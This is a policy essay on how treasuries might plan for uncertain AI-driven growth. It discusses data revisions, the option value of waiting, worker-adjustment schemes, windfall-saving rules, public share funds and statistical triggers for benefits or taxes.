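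Revisions to productivity data can be larger than the AI effect a ministry is looking for. In September 2026 Britain's statistics office published new estimates of working hours, which raised its estimate of growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% a year to 1.0%. The change is three times the boost that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects from AI, and came almost two years after the period ended. The estimate for output per worker changed by only 0.1 points, and the OBR says this is the measure that matters for tax. A ministry should therefore watch output per worker and distrust any sign of an AI boom that appears only in output per hour.

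Fast growth would be much easier to recognise. If the OBR's forecast errors follow a bell curve, its fan chart implies only about a one-in-fifty chance that growth would reach 4% in 2027 by ordinary luck. Three extra percentage points of growth would therefore stand out within a year or so. But for several years a treasury could not tell the "AI disappoints" scenario from "slow and shared", or either of them from the first half of a late boom.

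### Whether scenarios change decisions

Much of the evidence on scenarios comes from individual cases, often told by the planners themselves, as Wack did for Shell. British practice offers a partial check because the Treasury has to reply formally to the OBR's report on long-term risks. The 2025 report warned that the government would lose fuel duty as drivers switched to electric cars. That November the government announced a new duty on electric vehicles, which the OBR expects to replace about a quarter of the lost revenue. The loss was one of Wack's near-certainties because the law already requires the switch, whereas few of the risks from AI are that certain.

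The government announced its reform of the triple lock less than three months after the OBR's July 2026 scenarios showed the rule's long-run cost. But the OBR had warned about that cost for years, and a new chancellor had taken office in July, so the scenarios may have had little to do with the reform. A House of Lords committee has urged the OBR to keep trying to raise interest in its long-term report, which suggests that the report gets limited attention in Parliament.

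Ministers also quote the scenarios that suit them. The same UK government reply cites the 2024 case with 2.5% productivity growth, in which debt stays below 100% of GDP for fifty years, to support its investment plans. In the United States, debt kept rising as a share of GDP in all but one of the CBO scenarios that the American Action Forum reviewed, but Congress has not stabilised it despite the warning.

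Scenarios can distort judgement as well. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many detailed futures and then give the odds of each, their probabilities added up to far more than 100%. The most open-minded experts were affected most. A vivid account of a take-off could make it seem more likely to officials than the evidence warrants, so the people who write the scenarios should not be the only ones who judge the odds.

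The Dutch went further than most governments by tying the budget to a scenario. From 1994 the finance minister, Gerrit Zalm, set spending ceilings using a deliberately cautious growth rate of about 2% a year. The economy grew by about 4% a year in the late 1990s, and the budget was in surplus by 2000. The government then cut taxes in 2001, just as growth slowed, and by 2003 the deficit was above 3% of GDP. The cautious scenario had kept ministers from spending the extra revenue before it arrived, but once it did, they treated it as permanent.

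## Acting before the answer is known

A government that has to decide before forecasters agree can take one of three courses. It can leave policy alone until AI's effects are clear. It can now start small programmes that would matter if those effects turned out to be large. Or it can legislate a trigger, a rule that changes taxes or benefits when a published statistic crosses a set value.

### What waiting is worth

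Waiting makes sense when a decision is hard to reverse and time will bring better information. Economists call the value of being able to choose later "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land, which nobody can fully restore afterwards.

Suppose a treasury thinks AI is equally likely to add a lot or a little to growth, and expects to know which in five years. It is considering a permanent tax cut and, separately, a small scheme for people who lose their jobs. Heavy job losses happen only if AI adds a lot. Each point in the table is a net benefit worth 1% of a year's GDP. Where a cell has two figures, the first covers the next five years and the second covers the years after.

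| Decision | AI adds much | AI adds little | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut taxes now | 1 + 10 = 11 | −1 − 8 = −9 | 1 |
| Wait, and cut taxes only if AI has added much | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Start a small scheme now and expand it if needed | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Wait, and build a scheme only if needed | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The tax cut looks worthwhile today because its average payoff is above zero. Waiting is better still, because the treasury gives up one point of early benefit but avoids a nine-point loss. The option value is the difference between the average payoffs of waiting and acting now, four points.

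If the government waits to build the support scheme, it loses the chance to have one ready in time. A scheme that already has staff and records can reach people before they give up looking for work. One built afterwards reaches many of them too late, so it is worth three points instead of ten.

Ministers can use this result without accepting the even odds. Cutting taxes now is the better choice only if the chance of a large AI effect is above 90%, while starting the scheme now is better if that chance is above one in seven.

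The value of waiting also depends on how much the treasury learns. If after five years it read the evidence correctly only three times in four, waiting to cut taxes would be worth 2.75 points. If it learned nothing, waiting would be worth one point, the same as cutting taxes now. British statisticians have revised their estimate of productivity growth by more than the effect of AI in most forecasts, so a treasury should not count on the full four points.

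### The case against waiting

Dynan and colleagues think the main advantage of waiting is that Congress could aim its policies at harm that had already appeared. But they argue that agencies need time to collect and analyse data, and that legislators then need more time to agree. Most of the policy debate about Chinese imports took place after the damage had set in.

They also argue that delay could make some policies impossible to pass. If AI's gains went mostly to owners of capital, those owners would gain political influence and might block a tax or a public fund that Congress could have passed earlier. Nobody has measured how quickly this would happen, and concentrated gains could instead increase support for such policies. The same paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that billionaires should support well-designed progressive taxes because otherwise they will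 get badly designed ones.

One proposal is to start a small worker programme and modest share purchases now, because Congress could expand them faster than it could create them. The alternative is to write both into law now, with triggers that start them later.

### A small scheme that can grow

The model for the worker programme is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1962. It paid for up to three years of training and for help with job searches and moving house. Workers aged 50 and over could also get wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. Under that formula, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year, before any cap. Authorisation for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in 2022, so Congress would have to renew it before expanding it.

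In the 2021 fiscal year the programme had $633.6 million and served 107,454 people, according to The Center Square, which works out at about $5,900 each. If AI adds little, reviving it at that size would cost about 0.002% of GDP a year. Serving all 3 million people out of work in the job-loss scenario would cost about $18 billion, or 0.06% of GDP, at the same cost per head. The cost per head would probably be higher, though, because the programme would have to grow nearly thirtyfold and find trainers and caseworkers quickly.

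The evidence on results is moderately encouraging. Dynan and colleagues cite studies showing that wage insurance raised employment and earnings in the short run, and that the programme's training raised earnings for most of a decade before the effect faded. Anthropic (2026) cites American evidence that wage insurance pays for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax receipts, but notes that studies from Canada and Germany are less favourable. Short training courses that employers help to design do better than traditional government retraining.

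Elmendorf, the former CBO director, would put training and job placement first, because the United States has needed them for decades. He would open the programme to people who lost their jobs for any reason, because officials are bad at working out the cause. Opening it to everyone who lost a job makes it more expensive, but also useful even if AI has less effect than expected.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* goes further and recommends strengthening unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research group Equitable Growth, objects that the insurance was designed for temporary job loss, not for lasting changes in the kinds of work available. In *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and the former senator Phil Gramm reject both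 approaches, arguing that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle.

The plan to start small and expand later could fail because Congress has to vote for the expansion. Trade Adjustment Assistance, for example, stayed small throughout the surge in Chinese imports.

### Saving a windfall

If AI adds a lot to growth, the treasury will also need a way to avoid spending temporary revenue on permanent promises. Norway pays all of the state's income from oil and gas into its wealth fund and limits what ministers may take out each year. Parliament created the fund in 1990, six years before the government made the first deposit, but agreed the limit on withdrawals only in 2001, when the fund already held several years of oil money.

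Chile depends on copper. Since 2001 it has set its budget as though copper sold at its long-run price and the economy were growing at its trend rate. Independent panels of experts estimate both. When copper is expensive, the extra revenue goes into savings, including a stabilisation fund that held about $20 billion at the end of 2008. Copper prices had collapsed by then, and in 2009 the government withdrew about $9 billion to support the economy. By the end of 2021, after the pandemic, the fund held about $2.5 billion.

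The Chilean experts raised their estimate of the long-run copper price during the boom, from $0.99 a pound for the 2006 budget to $3.02 for 2012, so the amount that counted as a windfall shrank as high prices lasted. A panel estimating trend growth during an AI boom would face the same temptation to raise its estimate, and trend growth is the number that economists dispute most.

AI revenue is also harder to identify than copper revenue. A practical rule could track the taxes whose revenue rises first in a boom. If corporation tax and capital gains tax usually bring in 2.5% of GDP and rise to 4%, the extra 1.5% of GDP would go to reducing debt. The government could still undo the saving by borrowing more for something else, so the rule would have to limit total borrowing too.

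The rule costs nothing if AI adds little to growth, because receipts never rise above normal. If AI produces a surge like that of the 1990s, when the internet boom raised federal revenue by 2.2% of GDP, the rule would save about $700 billion a year at today's prices.

### Buying shares with borrowed money

A public fund that owned shares would give the government a claim on profits in addition to the taxes it collects on them. Dynan and colleagues give two reasons to prefer ownership to taxation. First, a narrow majority can cut a tax rate, but giving up shares would meet more legal and political obstacles. Second, companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits, but they do so to leave more for shareholders, who would include the fund. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

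A country with a budget deficit would have to borrow the money or raise taxes. Japan's public sector, including the central bank and the public pension funds, owed 270% of GDP in mid-2024 and held financial assets worth 192% of GDP, including foreign securities worth 62% and Japanese shares worth 42%. Chien, Du and Lustig (2025), in *Japan's Debt Puzzle*, calculate that if the state had held six-month government bills instead of shares and foreign assets, its net debt would have passed 180% of GDP by 2024, compared with the actual 81%.

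Much of that success came from cheap funding. The Bank of Japan bought more than half of the government's bonds and paid for them by creating bank reserves, on which interest averaged 0.1% from 1997 to 2024. *What about Japan?* (Chien, Cole and Lustig, 2026) estimates that the profit above funding costs was 6.25% of GDP a year from 2013 to 2023, and that it would have been 2.75% without the central bank's bond buying. If the government had also paid to protect itself against changes in the yen's value, it would have lost an estimated 0.38% of GDP a year.

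The Japanese state has also taken on large risks. Chien, Du and Lustig estimate that a one-point rise in interest rates would increase its net debt by about 38% of GDP, because long-lived assets would lose value while the cost of short-term borrowing rose. Taxpayers or bondholders would bear the loss.

They doubt that the United States could copy Japan. Foreigners hold about 30% of US government bonds, compared with less than 10% of Japan's. American households keep deposits worth 62% of GDP, compared with 189% in Japan, so American savers would be quicker to move their money if the government held interest rates down. Investors who saw a large, risky fund behind the debt would ask for a higher rate, which would cancel the gain.

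This objection is weaker for a small fund. Suppose Congress borrowed 1% of GDP, about $310 billion, at 5.4% to buy a broad range of shares. Interest would cost about $17 billion a year. If AI did less than expected and shares fell by a fifth, the fund would lose about $60 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. If shares tripled, it would gain about $620 billion, which would pay for only six weeks of a $15,000 yearly income for every American.

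A modest fund is therefore worth having mainly because it could grow. Setting one up would also let the government settle awkward questions early, such as whether the fund may vote its shares or invest in unlisted companies. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, so a fund that bought only listed shares could miss much of the gain.

Budget offices would have to allow for risk when projecting the fund's returns. If shares return 7% and the government borrows at 5.4%, a fund worth 25% of GDP would appear to improve the budget by 0.4% of GDP a year. Counting that gain in full would encourage ministers to spend money that a fall in share prices could wipe out.

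Anthropic would rather give people their own investment accounts, possibly funded in part with shares in AI companies. It argues that the accounts have to start before job losses appear. Money invested at 7% a year grows by about 40% in five years and almost quadruples in twenty. Anthropic accepts that the accounts could not make up for jobs that disappear soon. It has an interest in the proposal, since its business may help cause those losses and rising support for AI companies would benefit it.

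### Tax and payment systems built ahead of need

A new tax or benefit is of little use if officials cannot collect or pay it. Anthropic notes that many states' unemployment systems could not keep up with claims during the pandemic. Some took months to pay emergency extensions, and states made billions of dollars of improper payments. Better systems would also be useful in an ordinary recession, so most of the money spent on them would not be wasted if AI added little to growth.

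The United States has no national value added tax, and setting one up would take years because businesses would have to register and keep new records. If Congress wanted a consumption tax to raise 1% of GDP, the government would lose about $310 billion in revenue for each year of delay. Starting the tax early at a very low rate would shorten the delay, but it would impose paperwork on every business for little revenue, and opponents would expect the rate to rise.

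Another argument for consumption taxes concerns timing. Dynan and colleagues point out that a government could introduce one after owners of capital had made extraordinary gains but before they had spent most of them. Waiting therefore loses less revenue with a consumption tax than with a profits tax, because companies may already have earned and paid out the profits.

Taxes on AI itself would need more preparation. Anthropic lists possible levies on computing power, revenue, or the amount of text AI systems process. Dynan and colleagues warn that defining an AI company would be daunting. A government could require firms to report these quantities now, without taxing them, to find out which it can measure.

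### Which statistic should set off a trigger

A trigger avoids the need for a vote when legislators may be slow or divided. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a worker programme if unemployment stays above a set level, and buying shares if capital's share of income stays above a set level. Anthropic proposes different responses for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and higher than any past rate.

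The unemployment rate is familiar and published quickly, but it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet the rate fell to 4.0% because the workforce shrank by about 178,000. The rate could also fall while AI eliminated jobs, if the people who lost them stopped looking for work.

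Dynan and colleagues' scenarios can be used to test different triggers. In the job-loss scenario, unemployment rises by one point over ten years and the share of adults in the workforce falls by one point. In the profits-only scenario, unemployment rises by two points over thirty years and that share falls by four points. The table is based on a starting unemployment rate of 4%, changes spread evenly over time, and no recession.

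| Trigger | Job losses | Profits only |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 5% | Year 10 | Year 15 |
| Unemployment reaches 6.5% | Never | Never |
| Unemployment rises half a point within a year | Never | Never |
| Employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 falls 1.5 points in ten years | Year 9 | Year 9 |

Unemployment would not reach 6.5%, a threshold American law uses to extend unemployment benefits, even in the scenario in which 6% of workers lose their place in the labour market. Nor would it reach Anthropic's 10% threshold, though the company also recommends watching wages, participation and labour's share of income. The employment rate is a better measure because it takes account of people who have stopped looking for work. Limiting it to ages 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of an ageing population.

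An employment trigger would also respond to ordinary recessions. Between 2007 and 2009 the employment rate for this age group fell by about five points. Activating the programme in a recession would do little harm if it helps anyone who has lost a job, as Elmendorf recommends, since people need the help then too.

Capital's share of income is a poor trigger for government purchases of company shares. Share prices tend to rise when investors expect higher profits, so by the time those profits appeared in the statistics, the government would be paying the higher price. Capital's share also moves with the business cycle, and statisticians revise the income figures behind it. In September 2024 they raised their estimate of growth in American national income for one quarter from 1.3% to 3.4% a year. The measure would better suit a slower decision, such as moving money from general taxation into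 Social Security when payroll tax falls behind GDP.

### Thresholds, revisions and false alarms

The United States has used triggers longest in unemployment insurance. When a state's unemployment rate crosses a legal threshold, benefits last 13 or 20 weeks longer than the usual 26. The thresholds are strict and states can decline the easier ones, so the extension rarely starts. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber note in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that national unemployment did not cross 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the recession.

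A rule based on changes in unemployment can act sooner. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of unemployment rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated eighteen designs, some using this rule, over the period 2001 to 2015. When they applied the rule to national unemployment, state unemployment rates never fell in the six months after a signal, and in about half of cases they rose by at least a point. When they applied it state by state, unemployment often stayed level or fell, partly because early state figures are unreliable.

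The drawback of acting sooner is that the rule can start payments while unemployment is still very low. The rule did not direct more of the money to weak labour markets in any of the simulations.

The national rule gave a false alarm in 2024. DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* reports that the three-month average unemployment rate had risen to 4.13% by July from a low of 3.60%, and attributes part of the rise to immigrants joining the workforce. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Sahm was not worried at the time that a recession had begun. By April 2026 the body that dates American recessions had still not declared one. An automatic programme would have paid out anyway, which would have been a small error if it extended benefits for a few months but a large one if it started a permanent income payment.

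Lawmakers also have to decide which version of a statistic counts. Rainey reported that revisions had removed 78,000 jobs from the totals for September and October 2026. A law can prevent disputes by using the first published figure and never reclaiming payments after a revision. The law should also name an independent agency to calculate the statistic and specify the method, since a government that can change the statistic can avoid the trigger, much as Argentina avoided a payment on its growth-linked warrants.

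A programme needs a rule for stopping as well as for starting. If benefits start and stop at the same unemployment rate, small changes in the rate can switch them on and off every few months. Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic ‘triggers’* describes several proposals, including a pandemic bill that would have ended extra payments in a state only when its average unemployment was below 7.5%, and the national average was below 5.5% and had fallen for two months in a row. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues distinguish a hard landing, where people lose the rest of their extension at once, from a soft one, where they keep some or all of the weeks they expected.

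### Triggers that legislators switched off

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 used a trigger to control the US federal deficit. It set deficit limits that fell to zero in 1991 and ordered automatic spending cuts if Congress missed them. In 1987 Congress moved the deadline for a zero deficit to 1993. In 1990, with a very large automatic cut due, it replaced the limits.

Medicare had a similar rule from 1997, which cut doctors' fees when spending on their services grew faster than a target. Congress let one cut take effect in 2002, then postponed later cuts 17 times before repealing the formula in 2015. The spending cuts Congress set up in 2011 took effect in 2013, but it later raised the spending limits four times. Germany has treated its automatic pension adjustments in much the same way.

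Congress is more willing to pay money out, but does so unevenly. It has extended unemployment benefits in every recession for forty years, but emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to zero. Doctors and pensioners are better organised to protect their income than unemployed people are. A trigger that pays displaced workers could therefore survive a recession but lose its funding in a slow decline that affects a minority of voters.

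Budget rules discourage Congress from passing such triggers. The CBO compares a bill with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions, so automatic benefits count as a new cost. But Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that automatic rules would cost little or no more than what Congress already does.

### The case for borrowing less

Opponents of triggers can find their best evidence in the same simulations. For a given cost, Congress's improvised extensions went to weaker labour markets than the automatic rules would have reached. Legislators could see things that the unemployment rate left out. A trigger that Congress passes in 2027 would also commit voters in 2035 to a judgement about AI that may look foolish by then. Later legislators could repeal it, but they would need the votes, and recipients would resist. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues caution that Congress may not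 act as well next time, and workers cannot plan around help that depends on a vote.

Another objection is that ordinary deficit reduction is better insurance than any programme for AI. Third Way expects AI to help the budget modestly and concludes that only hard choices on taxes and spending will make the budget sustainable. Lower debt leaves room to borrow in any later emergency.

The debt formula gives some support to this view. If a government improves its primary balance by 1% of GDP for ten years, with interest and growth both at 4%, its debt ends 10 points of GDP lower than it otherwise would. If AI adds three points to growth while interest stays at 4%, the reduction is about 9 points, and if AI adds twenty points it is about 5. If growth stays at 4% and interest rises to 5.5%, the reduction is nearly 11 points. Cutting the deficit therefore lowers debt most when AI adds little to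 growth, which is when a treasury needs the help.

The deficit cut would also require about $310 billion a year in higher taxes or lower spending, nearly 500 times the 2021 budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Cancelling the worker scheme would do almost nothing to reduce the deficit. A government could sensibly run the scheme while cutting the deficit, since the cut would not train workers or build a system to pay them.

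The case for reducing deficits now is weaker if AI makes future generations much richer, because today's taxpayers would be giving up income to spare wealthier people some debt. On the other hand, AI may raise the return on investment, which is a reason to save more. Dynan and colleagues conclude that economic theory does not settle whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits.

Congress could also use a trigger to schedule the deficit reduction, by legislating a tax rise for 2031 that lapses if growth has been, say, a point above the CBO's forecast by then. Legislators who expect an AI boom could vote for it because they think it would never take effect, while sceptics could vote for it because they expect taxes to rise. The record since 1985 suggests that Congress would try to cancel the rise as 2031 approached, but it would have to vote openly to borrow more, and the CBO would count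 the cancellation as a cost.
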